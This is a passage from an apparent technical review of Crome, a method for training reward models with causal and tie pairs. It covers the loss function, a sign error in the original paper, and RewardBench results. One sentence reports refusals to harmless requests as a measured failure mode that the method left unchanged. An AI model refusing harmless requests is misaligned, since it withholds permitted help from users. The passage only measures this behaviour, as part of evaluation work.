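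$$-\sum_{\text{winner}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{tie}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The first sum covers both the original preferences and the causal pairs, and it rewards a higher score for the winner. The second sum is smallest when a tied pair has equal scores. The paper prints the second sum with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward large differences. The team set $\lambda=1$.

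When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the altered answers, one 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1% on RewardBench's Safety subset and from 63.6% to 72.3% on Chat Hard. When Crome chose among several responses, it selected fewer harmful ones, and the rate of refusals to harmless requests stayed about the same. A reward model that had only become less sensitive to everything would be unlikely to do that.

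In three of six comparisons on Chat Hard, Crome scored 1.0 to 3.3 points below an earlier method that also used mismatched questions and answers. Every pair also requires calls to a large model, and the reward model learns only about the qualities that the large model lists. If the list for advice to Maya leaves out whether her brother consented, no pair will train the reward model to consider consent.

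The ties are harder to use with a classifier that reads only a scenario, because there is no separate question to replace with an unrelated one. A developer would have to use checked paraphrases as ties instead, which reintroduces the risk of distortion.
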